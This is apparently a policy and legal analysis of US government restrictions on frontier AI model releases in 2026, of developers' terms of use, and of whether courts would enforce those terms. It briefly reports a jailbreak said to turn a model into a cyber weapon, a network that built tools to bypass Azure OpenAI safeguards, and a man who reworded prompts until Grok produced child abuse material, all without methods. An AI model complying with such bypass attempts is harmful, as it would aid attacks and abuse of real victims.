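The White House's cybersecurity and science-policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and it agreed without receiving a letter like Anthropic's. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get early access, with Amazon's Bedrock as one way to reach the model. The preview began on 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic.

OpenAI said publicly that it had told the government which partners were taking part. In a memo to staff that The Information obtained, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Approving each customer means that officials could reject one, whereas sharing a list might mean only that they knew who was on it. Altman's version deserves more weight because he had good reason to describe the arrangement accurately to the staff who had to carry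 it out.

OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it. It argued that government control of access should not become the long-term default, because such control keeps the best tools from businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It called the preview a short-term step towards a wider release.

That release came on 9 July. Axios' July *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions, but a White House official disputed this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release. The official was right about the law, since no order had ever restricted GPT-5.6, but the statement is difficult to reconcile with Altman's memo.

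### What customers could do about it

Lutnick had the final say over the customer list for Mythos 5, and according to Altman, the government also had the final say for GPT-5.6. Neither set of customers had a published standard to consult. Anthropic said the Mythos 5 organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign connections evidently mattered too, since Semafor reported that US officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

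The security firm would have struggled under criteria like these because it runs no power grid or bank, even if some of its clients do. The exemption for Mythos 5 covered the listed organisations and their foreign employees, with no mention of their suppliers. A bank on the list therefore could not assume that the exemption covered a security contractor whose developers worked from Canada.

The promises on record came from Anthropic. The published extracts from Lutnick's letters don't oblige a listed organisation to supervise the model, keep records or limit what its staff do with it. Such duties may exist in the unpublished parts or in Anthropic's contracts. The published part of the scheme regulated who could use Mythos 5 and left the details of its use to the developer and the customer.

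One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to set the directive aside. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion argued it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute, and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

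Better identity checks would have solved only part of Legion's problem. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, Legion's American staff could have kept working, but its Canadian developers would still have lost access. Legion did not blame Anthropic. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes the complaint as saying that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only obeyed the government under threat of enforcement.

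No judge ruled on the controls. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that the government lifted them a week after Legion sued, and that Legion had dropped the case by 7 July. The shutdown of Fable 5 had lasted less than three weeks, which is long enough to damage a small company but too short for a court to decide most lawsuits. The government can therefore use the same power again without a court having decided whether it is lawful.

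A company left out of the GPT-5.6 preview had even weaker grounds for a legal claim than Legion, which could at least point to an order. OpenAI had limited the preview at the government's request, and the executive order gave outsiders no enforceable rights. A business that had never had access to GPT-5.6 would also have found it hard to claim that OpenAI owed it access.

The letter to Anthropic received little scrutiny inside the government either. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that it had not gone through interagency review. He explained that "is informed" letters do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications for export licences (S&P Global, 2026).

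### Was this licensing without a statute?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the president now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, all without authority from Congress and mostly in secret. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, imagines an election year in which the government declares the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has reported such a case. But when the criteria are unpublished, a company that lost out to a politically favoured competitor would have trouble finding out why.

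The government defended its decision by citing the danger the model posed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could turn Fable 5 into a cyber weapon. He said the administration turned to export controls as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own systems. Kessler told Congress that the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, as the press had suggested.

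If that assessment was right, speed mattered because the model was already on sale. Congress had not created a procedure for recalling it, but an "is informed" letter could take effect the same evening.

Anthropic disputed the facts. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and said that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to get Fable 5 back on sale, but the government did not publish evidence against them. If they are correct, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities. This and the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic led some observers to suspect that the company was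 the real target.

Both critics accept that the government should have some power to restrict AI models. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Both object to a cabinet secretary restricting models by private letter, without a published standard.

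The directive to Anthropic was legally a licensing requirement, though formally only for foreign users, whereas OpenAI could have refused the government's request without breaking any law. In practice, the directive gave the request much of its force. When a member of the House committee asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the route in the executive order. A developer that hears this from the head of the agency will treat a request about its customers much like an approval condition. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the government handled these releases, even though the White House is right that no general licensing law exists.

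The executive order called for a framework that might have settled how customers qualify. The administration reportedly completed it in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained. The order itself gives only an outline: a classified threshold, up to 30 days of government access, and joint selection of trusted partners. A security firm hoping to become a trusted partner could not learn from the order what evidence to provide, whether buying through a reseller would count against it, or whom to ask for reasons if it was rejected.

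## What do developers' terms require of businesses that build on their models?

Any business that builds on a frontier model through an account has accepted the developer's terms, whether or not a government has attached conditions to the model. These terms usually span several documents. The main agreement covers payment, liability and the right to build products. It also incorporates an acceptable-use policy and further terms for particular features, so the business accepts them all at once.

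OpenAI's current business agreement dates from 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry on a website that tracks online terms. OpenAI's newer *Service terms* (2026), dated 13 November, set the rules for individual features and override the main agreement wherever the two conflict. A deployer that checks only the agreement it signed can therefore miss a rule that overrides it.

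### What a deployer agrees to

OpenAI lets business customers build its models into their own applications and offer those applications to end users. xAI gives its enterprise customers a similar right.

Under the terms that OpenAI offers to US government buyers through the reseller Carahsoft, the customer must not use the service unlawfully, breach OpenAI's policies or violate other people's rights. It also must not try to reverse-engineer the service, let minors use it without a parent's consent or, with some exceptions, use the model's output to develop competing AI models. The customer also promises not to "permit" its end users to do any of these things.

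OpenAI sets extra rules for some features. Customers that use its synthetic voice tool must have the consent of anyone whose voice they reproduce, and must disclose that AI generated the speech. Nobody may use the image features to help identify a person. OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosis or treatment, and users of its healthcare product must not ask it to analyse medical images or heart traces.

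Developers' terms often require human review when their models are used in professional services. *Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) surveyed 20 standard contracts for chat-based AI services from 13 American, European and Chinese providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It assessed business and consumer terms for customers in the UK and the rest of Europe against English and EU law. Drawing on the survey, the law firm Marks & Clerk warns lawyers in *Understanding AI provider terms before deployment* that some terms require a qualified professional to review all output, and some require the lawyer to tell the client about the AI. A law firm that buys a research tool may have to follow such a rule because the tool's maker agreed to it in a contract with the developer of the underlying model.

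The hypothetical security firm sells an agent, so it needs to know how closely a person must supervise it. OpenAI's November terms make users of its own agentic features responsible for what those features do, and require oversight appropriate to the task and its possible consequences. It is unclear whether this extends to agents that customers build through the API. An older, undated version of OpenAI's main agreement, the *Business Terms*, makes API customers responsible for evaluating output, with human review "as appropriate". Neither text gives a test for whether a customer has reviewed too little, so the security firm could read only the final report of each attack and argue that this was appropriate.

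OpenAI has replaced its older Business Terms, but the newer list of restrictions is nearly the same. The older terms let OpenAI use a customer's inputs and outputs to enforce its policies, giving it a contractual basis for monitoring. That basis does not extend to a server owner's signed permission, which Anthropic could at least ask for under the verification clause in its terms on AWS.

The two companies can also suspend customers on slightly different grounds. Under the older terms, OpenAI could suspend a customer or a single end user for "repeated or material violations", or to prevent a credible risk of harm. An attack on a stranger's server would meet that standard, but a minor first breach by one client might not. Anthropic's terms would allow suspension for such a breach.

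Developers can change many of these rules without asking their customers. OpenAI's older agreement incorporated its existing policies and "any other guidelines or policies we may provide in writing", so OpenAI could add a rule to the contract by publishing a policy. A customer can terminate if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but it must give notice within five business days of being notified by OpenAI, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026). That is very little time for a company whose only product runs on the model. By comparison, Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of new terms on AWS.

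### 127 kinds of prohibited use

The most detailed count of what developers prohibit is more than two years old. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. For each developer, he checked the terms of service, then the licence for its main model, then any separate policy those documents made binding. He read the policies line by line and listed 127 restrictions, treating two as the same only if their wording was nearly identical.

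Anthropic's policy contained 69 prohibitions and OpenAI's 46, while that of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had only six. Twenty-six developers explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation and 21 prohibited child abuse material, but only seven mentioned weapons. Counting prohibitions understates how much short policies restrict, because all 30 developers prohibited unlawful content, which covers child abuse material whether or not the policy mentions it.

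OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restricted legal and financial advice and some forms of surveillance. OpenAI and Anthropic also explicitly prohibited political uses such as campaigning and lobbying, but Google did not. A company selling a tool for writing campaign leaflets could therefore have built it on Google's model, but would have needed special permission to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

More than 40 of Klyman's 127 restrictions concern content that may be illegal anyway, such as fraud, malware and child abuse material. Some terms track a specific law. For example, OpenAI's older terms prohibited customers from processing protected health records until they signed the additional agreement that US health-privacy law requires. Other rules are the developer's own invention. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, barred customers from automatically posting its model's output to any public page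 that more than 100 people might see.

If a developer's terms repeat a legal rule, that rule still applies after the developer removes it from the terms, and a public authority can enforce it. Including it in the contract also lets the developer cut off a violator without waiting for a prosecution. A rule that the developer created itself lasts only as long as the developer keeps it. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses to make partnerships with armed forces easier. No regulator had to approve the change, and deployers that had turned away military customers because of the ban no longer had that reason.

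In China, developers have passed government rules on to users through their terms. Klyman found that Baidu and DeepSeek prohibited users from generating content that subverts state power or endangers national security, in language taken directly from official guidance issued in February 2024, which lists 31 risks that developers must address. China's Interim Measures also require providers to act against users who break the law, for instance by limiting functions or suspending the service. This arrangement is close to an approval condition on contract terms. It shows that the method can work quickly, and that a government can use it to suppress political speech as easily as to prevent cyberattacks.

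### One prohibition, from the developer to the client

The most important rule for the security firm is that nobody may use the model to break into a computer system without permission. Doing so is a crime in the United States and many other countries, so a developer's general ban on unlawful use covers it.

If the firm buys the model from a reseller, the ban must be part of the reseller's contract. A 2024 agreement that OpenAI supplied through Carahsoft "refers to and incorporates" OpenAI's policies. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, where one contract makes a second document binding by referring to it. The reseller does not have to copy out the rules, and the buyer may never read them. If the security firm had bought the model under the same wording, it would have promised to obey the ban.

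Enforcement is harder for a reseller that offers models from many developers. For each pair of developers' policies, Klyman calculated the share of the 127 restrictions that both included or both left out. Anthropic's policy matched those of the other developers then on AWS on less than 60% of the restrictions. A reseller could enforce each policy separately, with different filters for each model. Or it could apply the strictest rule on each subject to every model, but that would prohibit uses that a customer's chosen developer allows. Klyman found little evidence that resellers had built tools to enforce the developers' policies.

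The last contract in the chain is between the firm and its clients. A few words in the firm's agreement with the developer determine whether the firm must include the ban in that contract.

| What the customer agrees to | Where the wording appears | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| It "will not permit" end users to break the rule | The general restrictions of OpenAI | The customer must not allow the prohibited use, but need not put any particular term in its own contracts |
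| It "will ensure" that end users follow the rule | The API terms of OpenAI, for use in line with its technical documentation | The customer is responsible for the result and may choose how to achieve it |
| It "must require" end users to follow the rule | The synthetic-voice terms of OpenAI | The customer must impose the rule on its end users |
| It must bind end users to an enforceable agreement that protects the developer equally well | Microsoft's terms for Black Forest Labs' models | The customer must obtain a contract that meets a minimum standard |

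The bottom two rows are flow-down clauses. The top two make the customer responsible for its end users but don't require those users to promise anything. A sensible customer will usually get a promise from them anyway to protect itself, but a start-up that copied its client contract from the internet may not.

Suppose the firm's contract with its clients has no term about who owns the systems under test. A client submits the address of a competitor's server, and the agent breaks in. OpenAI can suspend the firm, although the firm may argue that it never "permitted" an attack it did not know was unauthorised. Neither OpenAI nor the reseller has a contract with the client, so neither can sue it for breaking the ban. The firm cannot claim that the client broke a promise about ownership, and if the competitor sues the firm, no clause makes the client cover the cost. Criminal law fills some of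 the gap, since the client may have committed an offence whatever its contract said.

Now suppose the developer requires a person to approve every attempt to exploit a flaw, although no law requires this. The firm has promised a client fully automatic tests every night. The client can insist on those tests without breaking the law or its contract, so the firm must break its agreement with either the client or the developer. A flow-down clause in the client's contract would have let the firm pause each test until someone approved it. Flow-down clauses therefore matter much more for rules that developers invent than for rules they copy from law.

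A clause that binds only the client may not be enough. If the client is a consultancy that orders tests for its own customers, someone still has to bind those customers. OpenAI's synthetic-voice clause requires the deployer to bind its end users, but does not require those users to bind anyone else. For the security firm, a better clause would require the client to promise that it owns each system or has the owner's written permission, and to provide proof on request. The client would also have to get the same promise from anyone it orders a test for.

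### Licences for downloadable models

Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's sample let people download the weights of their main model. These developers have no account to suspend, so they attach their rules to the permission to copy and use the model. A deployer that breaks the rules can lose that permission, and any further copying may infringe the developer's copyright.

This depends on the developer having a copyright in the weights, which is legally uncertain. Passing the rules on is also difficult. Some developers use standard "responsible AI" licences with a fixed list of prohibited uses. Klyman reports the argument that these licences fail when a company passes the model on, because that company has no duty to enforce the restrictions against the next recipient and the original developer cannot sue that recipient. The restrictions may also not cover other software that works with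 the model. If the security firm ran a downloaded model and sent its clients only reports, the clients would never receive a copy of the model or need a licence for it.

Developers have tried other ways to keep some control. The licence for Falcon 180B, the Technology Innovation Institute's model, prohibited users from offering it through an API, according to an April 2024 post by Klyman. Anyone who wanted to sell access that way would have needed separate permission, which gave the institute a chance to negotiate. Alibaba's licence for its Qwen-VL model restricted companies with more than 100 million users. Such a limit is easier to check than a rule about use, because a company can't easily hide that many users, but it doesn't restrict small companies with dangerous products.

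Under OpenAI's November terms, customers may use some downloadable software only with OpenAI's online service. They may not modify or redistribute this software, and must delete every copy when the agreement ends. If the software is useless without the service, OpenAI can still enforce its rules by closing the customer's account. This would not work for a complete model that runs on the customer's own machines.

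Licences can still influence companies that developers don't monitor. By 2024 more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 licence, so Meta's list of prohibited uses had spread well beyond its own models. Klyman expects businesses to follow such licences mostly because their lawyers want to avoid legal claims, which is a plausible motive for a bank but not for a criminal.

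### Who pays when something goes wrong

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a claim. OpenAI's older terms required customers to indemnify it against third-party claims related to their applications, even if they had broken no rule. The agreement capped most liability at the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, but the cap did not apply to indemnities.

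Suppose the security firm pays $200,000 a year for the model, and its agent causes $5 million of damage to a hospital. If the hospital recovers the $5 million from OpenAI, the firm has to reimburse OpenAI. If the hospital recovers it from the firm and the firm blames the model, the firm can normally recover no more than $200,000 from OpenAI, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. The clause gives the firm a strong reason to supervise its agent, but it also makes the firm pay for faults in a model that it cannot inspect or repair.

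In return, OpenAI's current terms indemnify API customers against claims that their use of the output infringes someone's intellectual property, but not if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features or combined the output with another company's products. The first exception gives customers a reason to leave safeguards on. The second could remove much of the protection, because most deployers' business is combining a model's output with other software. Even without these exceptions, the indemnity would not help the security firm with the hospital's claim, because it covers only intellectual property.

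Two surveys indicate how common such terms are. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) started with two lists of generative AI products, one ranked by web traffic and one that a law firm compiled from its clients' interests, and removed unsuitable products to leave 86. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025. At least two assistants coded each set of terms, and Newman and Sawicki resolved disagreements.

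The terms for 75 of the 86 products required users to indemnify the provider, and in 60 of those cases simply using the service could trigger this duty. Only two sets of terms promised to indemnify users against copyright claims over output. Eighty-four excluded or limited warranties, which are promises about how well the product works. Eighty-three allowed one party to change the terms without the other's consent, and 47 allowed this without meaningful notice.

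These figures apply more to consumers and small businesses than to deployers with large accounts. Newman and Sawicki excluded the AI cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as four business products whose suppliers relied on private agreements. Business terms can be more generous, as with OpenAI's indemnity for API customers. *The Roadmap episode 29* (2025), a review of ten contracts by the law firm Bristows, found that five offered a copyright commitment for output, three capped liability at twelve months' fees and one capped it at €10,000. Marks & Clerk describes most of the caps in the survey by Michels and colleagues as "tiny".

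*Terms of (Ab)Use*, a paper by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, found that the terms for six chatbots, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, all made users liable for what they put in and what came out. AIAL objects that users carry this liability regardless of how the provider trained the model or set up the service. The objection is weaker for the security firm than for a teenager using a chatbot, because the firm chooses the tools and writes the instructions, but it still applies when the harm stems from the model.

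### Safety, liability and competition

Developers use these contracts to prevent harm, to move liability to customers and to hold back competitors. One clause can serve more than one of these purposes. For example, a ban on malware protects the public and also lets the developer argue that the customer broke the contract if a victim sues.

There is good evidence that developers take at least some of the prohibitions seriously as safety measures. OpenAI reported that it removed some content that violated its policies from GPT-4's training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests. A company that wanted only legal protection would not need to do this. Detailed lists of prohibitions also help an honest deployer more than a general ban on harm would, because its engineers can turn the lists into product rules.

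However, developers agree much more about protecting themselves than about what to forbid customers to do. The great majority of the contracts that Newman and Sawicki studied include indemnities and warranty exclusions, whereas Klyman found that only seven of 30 policies explicitly banned weapons-related content. The comparison is rough, since the samples come from different years and Klyman counted specific wording. But if the terms were mainly meant to prevent harm, their lists of serious harms would probably be at least as uniform as their liability clauses.

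Restrictions on competitors were also widespread in 2024. Sixteen of Klyman's 30 developers prohibited customers from using their models to build a competing service, and another six prohibited training other models on their output. Developers can defend such restrictions on safety grounds, because a model trained on another's answers may acquire its abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's older terms went further than that argument justifies, since they let customers train a classifier on output but not distribute or sell the classifier. The security firm could have built a filter to detect dishonest clients but could not have sold it to other security firms.

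A regulator designing an approval condition would do better to name the prohibitions it cares about and leave the developer to enforce the rest at its own expense. Ordering developers to enforce their existing policies would be quick, but it would also put public authority behind their bans on competing products.

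## Would a court enforce those terms?

Suppose the security firm promises the developer that a person will approve every attack, and then lets its agent attack without approval. The developer can close the firm's account, but it might not win a lawsuit. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) calls the enforceability of AI terms questionable under US law, and says many licences for downloadable models are probably unenforceable.

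Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, argue that a developer probably has no copyright in what it supplies, so it has to rely on contract. A contract binds only people who agreed to it, and federal copyright law may override a contract that would give the developer the same rights as a copyright.

How much this helps a defendant depends on their dealings with the developer. The security firm signed a negotiated agreement and pays for the model. A freelancer might only have clicked through a sign-up page. A stranger might have received a copy of the model, or text the model wrote, from a customer without ever dealing with the developer.

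### Does the developer own anything it could license?

A copyright owner can stop anyone from copying the work, including people who never agreed to a licence. A copyright would therefore give the developer its best claim against them.

The developer probably has no copyright in the model's output. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced without a human author's creative control, and it compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. If anyone owns part of the output, it is more likely the user. Developers also tend to give up their claims. For example, OpenAI's consumer terms assign the company's rights in output, "if any", to the user.

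Whether copyright protects the weights is a closer question. A developer chooses the training data and method, but an automated process then sets billions of individual numbers. Henderson and Lemley conclude that the weights probably lack a human author. They add that weights are functional, and US copyright does not cover a procedure or method of operation. Courts do protect object code, which is also a long string of numbers that makes a computer do something, but Henderson and Lemley distinguish it because a compiler produces it from source code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. The distinction is sensible, but their conclusion is still a prediction about what courts will decide.

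A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data, but most developers select data largely by automatic filtering, which may not be creative enough to qualify. A developer that authors are suing would also find the claim awkward, because it would have to argue that its model contains the works in its training data. Copyright probably covers the software that runs the model, but users can usually run the same weights with other software.

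If Henderson and Lemley are right, a copyright claim against the stranger is unlikely to succeed. The security firm and the freelancer benefit less, because the developer can still sue them for breach of contract.

### When does breaking a term infringe copyright?

Even a developer with a valid copyright can use it to enforce only some of the terms in its licence. US courts distinguish terms that limit the licence from terms that are only promises. A user who copies outside the limits has no permission and infringes the copyright, while one who breaks a promise has only breached a contract.

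Robert Jacobsen, the plaintiff in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), had published free software for controlling model trains. Anyone could copy and change it "provided that" they met conditions such as describing their changes. A rival allegedly copied the code without meeting them. The appeals court held that these conditions limited the licence, so Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement. This mattered because he gave the software away, so if he had sued for breach of contract, he would have struggled to show that the breach had cost him money.

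The result was different in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). Blizzard's terms for the online game World of Warcraft banned bots, and MDY sold a bot that played the game automatically. The court treated the ban as a promise. It held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work, and playing with a bot did not. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement. (MDY still lost part of the case under a separate law against tools that bypass technical protections.)

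A rule that a person must approve each attack closely resembles Blizzard's ban. It governs what the firm does with the model, not how the firm copies it, so putting "provided that" in front of it would probably not make it a condition. A requirement to include the use policy with every copy of the weights is more likely to count as a condition, because it concerns distribution. If the security firm uses the model through an API, it never copies the weights, so the developer has to enforce its rules as promises.

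The distinction matters most when a stranger distributes copies of the weights outside the licence's limits. The developer could sue the stranger for copyright infringement if the weights were protected, but not for breaking a promise that only the customer had made.

### Did the customer agree to the terms?

The security firm's signature normally settles whether it agreed, even if nobody at the firm read the policies that the contract incorporates.

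For the freelancer, the answer depends on how the sign-up page is designed. US courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user must expressly accept, for example by ticking a box. They generally do not enforce "browsewrap" terms, which a website posts without asking users to accept them. A "sign-in wrap" falls between the two. It puts a notice near the sign-up button saying that using the service means accepting the terms. Courts ask whether the notice was reasonably conspicuous and whether the user's action clearly showed agreement.

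Henderson and Lemley describe this as a low bar, but xAI twice failed to clear it in 2026. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a user sued in California over privacy, and xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas, as its terms required. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that neither the sign-up page nor the chat page of xAI's chatbot, Grok, gave adequate notice of those terms. In *Rose v. X.AI*, a subscriber sued over automatic renewals, and xAI tried to force him into private arbitration. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), the judge found that the notice was at the very bottom of the screen, well below the sign-up buttons. Once the subscriber clicked "Sign up with email", he had no reason to read further.

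Both rulings concerned where and how a user could sue, not what he could do with Grok. But before enforcing xAI's acceptable-use policy, a court would also have to decide whether the user had agreed to the terms, because the policy is part of them. xAI could easily fix this defect by requiring users to tick a box accepting the terms.

Courts will probably be less sympathetic to businesses. MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025) reports that a California judge transferred a lawsuit by Eliza Labs, a company that works on AI agents, because the terms of the social network X contained a valid clause on where to sue. A customer that signs a negotiated agreement would find it even harder to claim that it had missed the terms.

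Someone who gets a model or its output secondhand has usually not agreed to the developer's terms. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. And if a security firm publishes a report that a model wrote, a rival developer can train on it without ever seeing the terms. In a similar case, Meta sued Bright Data for collecting posts from Facebook and Instagram. A court rejected the contract claim because Bright Data could reach the public posts without logging in.

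### Can copyright law override the contract?

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law. Federal law overrides, or "preempts", a state-law claim that amounts to a copyright claim. This can happen even when copyright does not protect the material. Otherwise, a company could use its terms of service to give itself the equivalent of a copyright in facts and ideas, which Congress left free for everyone to use.

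Courts disagree about how far copyright law preempts contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that an ordinary contract is not equivalent to a copyright, because it binds only those who agreed to it. Many courts follow this rule, under which preemption almost never defeats a contract claim.

The federal appeals court in New York has been more willing to reject such claims. Genius, a website where users transcribe song lyrics, did not own the lyrics, so it sued Google for breach of contract, alleging that Google had copied its transcriptions in violation of its terms. In 2022, the court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control copying. Henderson and Lemley say the federal appeals court in Cincinnati, and perhaps the one covering California, also reject the *ProCD* approach. When X tried to stop Bright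 Data from copying posts that belonged to X's users, a judge in California ruled against X on the related ground that its terms conflicted with the purposes of copyright law.

Under these decisions, a court could refuse to enforce a developer's ban on training other models with its model's output, because the ban restricts the reuse of text that the developer does not own. The ban may also conflict with competition law. Henderson and Lemley expect restrictions on competitors to be harder to enforce than terms on responsible use.

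The approval rule is much less likely to be preempted, since copyright gives nobody a right to control how a security firm attacks computers. A ban on distributing AI-written disinformation is harder to classify, because it restricts both deception and the distribution of text. Preemption therefore seriously threatens the terms that protect developers' market position, but it threatens the terms a safety regulator would care about much less.

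The security firm's payments also help the developer, because courts are less likely to hold that copyright law preempts a contract in which the customer promised to pay. The freelancer has a stronger argument for preemption if the account was free. The stranger has no contract to preempt, but preemption could defeat other claims the developer might bring, such as unjust enrichment.

### Which remedies prevent harm?

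Even if the developer proves that the security firm broke its promise, damages for breach of contract normally cover only the developer's own losses. If the firm's agent damages a hospital's computers, the hospital bears most of the loss. Unless the hospital sues the developer, the developer may be able to prove little more than the cost of investigating. Its reputation may also have suffered, but that harm is hard to value.

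The contract can partly solve this problem. An indemnity makes the firm cover any claim by the hospital. The contract could also set a sum owed for each breach, which a US court will generally enforce if it is a reasonable estimate of loss and not a punishment. Neither clause helps much against a freelancer with no money, and neither binds the stranger. Damages also come after the harm, so they prevent it only by deterring customers.

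An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a court can fine or jail those who disobey. It could require the firm to stop unapproved attacks, or to keep records showing who approved them. An injunction can prevent further harm, but the developer has to discover the breach, find the defendant and persuade a judge that money would not be enough. A foreign defendant may ignore the order. An injunction against a stranger running downloaded weights would also require a legal claim that does not depend on a contract.

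Termination is much faster. If the model runs on the developer's or a reseller's servers, whoever controls the account can stop the firm's requests within minutes. But termination does not compensate the hospital, and it cannot recall attack code the agent has already written.

### Computer-misuse law after *Van Buren*

Developers might also turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. It punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access, and it lets some victims sue. If breaking a developer's terms made access unauthorised, every misuse of a model could become a computer crime.

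The Supreme Court largely rejected this argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had used his valid login to search a licence-plate database for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database. A person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. The Court left open whether a contract alone could put part of a computer off limits or whether a technical barrier is needed.

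The security firm is in a similar position to the sergeant. It had permission to send requests to the model, so using the answers in an unapproved attack would not normally count as hacking the developer. But if its agent breaks into someone else's server, the server's owner may have a strong CFAA claim against the firm. The CFAA therefore helps the victim of the attack much more than the developer whose terms the firm broke.

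A developer has a stronger legal claim once it has revoked access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. By the same reasoning, a freelancer who returns under a false name after a ban could be liable, as could a person who uses a stolen API key. The developer would still have to prove a loss that qualifies under the statute, usually at least $5,000 within a year. This reasoning would not cover a stranger who runs the model on a private machine, because that person has not accessed the developer's computers.

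### The lawsuits so far

Microsoft brought the first major case in December 2024. It alleged in its *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* that a network had misused its Azure OpenAI service to make sexual images, including some of celebrities. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) reports that Microsoft claimed the group had stolen API keys. In February 2025, Microsoft named four people, located in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) describes them as developers of tools for bypassing safeguards.

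The court acted quickly. By 10 January 2025, a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website that Microsoft said was instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). A court can therefore help to stop misuse even when the defendants are abroad. However, the case is weak evidence on whether use policies bind customers, because it mainly concerns alleged intruders using other people's accounts.

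A more direct test began in July 2026, when xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man already facing criminal charges, in a federal court in Texas. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) reports that xAI accused him of opening accounts under false identities and rewording prompts until Grok produced child sexual abuse material. xAI is seeking damages, a permanent ban on his use of its platform, and compensation if his alleged victims sue the company. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) quotes xAI as saying he created "significant legal risk and reputational damage".

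The claimed losses raise the damages problem directly. If Harwood saw the same sign-up page as the plaintiffs in California, he could also argue that he never validly agreed to the terms, though a Texas court would not have to follow the California rulings. Even if xAI won, the case would show little about whether courts would enforce rules that exist only in a developer's terms, because the criminal law already prohibits what xAI alleges. The lawsuit also helps xAI argue that users, not the company, are responsible for Grok's images, which is a central issue in several cases against xAI.

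xAI has also used its terms against someone who says Grok harmed her. Ashley St. Clair sued the company in New York over sexual images of her that Grok had generated. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) reports that xAI then sued her in Texas for breaching its terms by bringing her case in New York. She told Fortune (2026) that the terms do not apply because her claim is not about her own use of the platform. A company that can enforce its terms can therefore use them to protect itself as well as the public.

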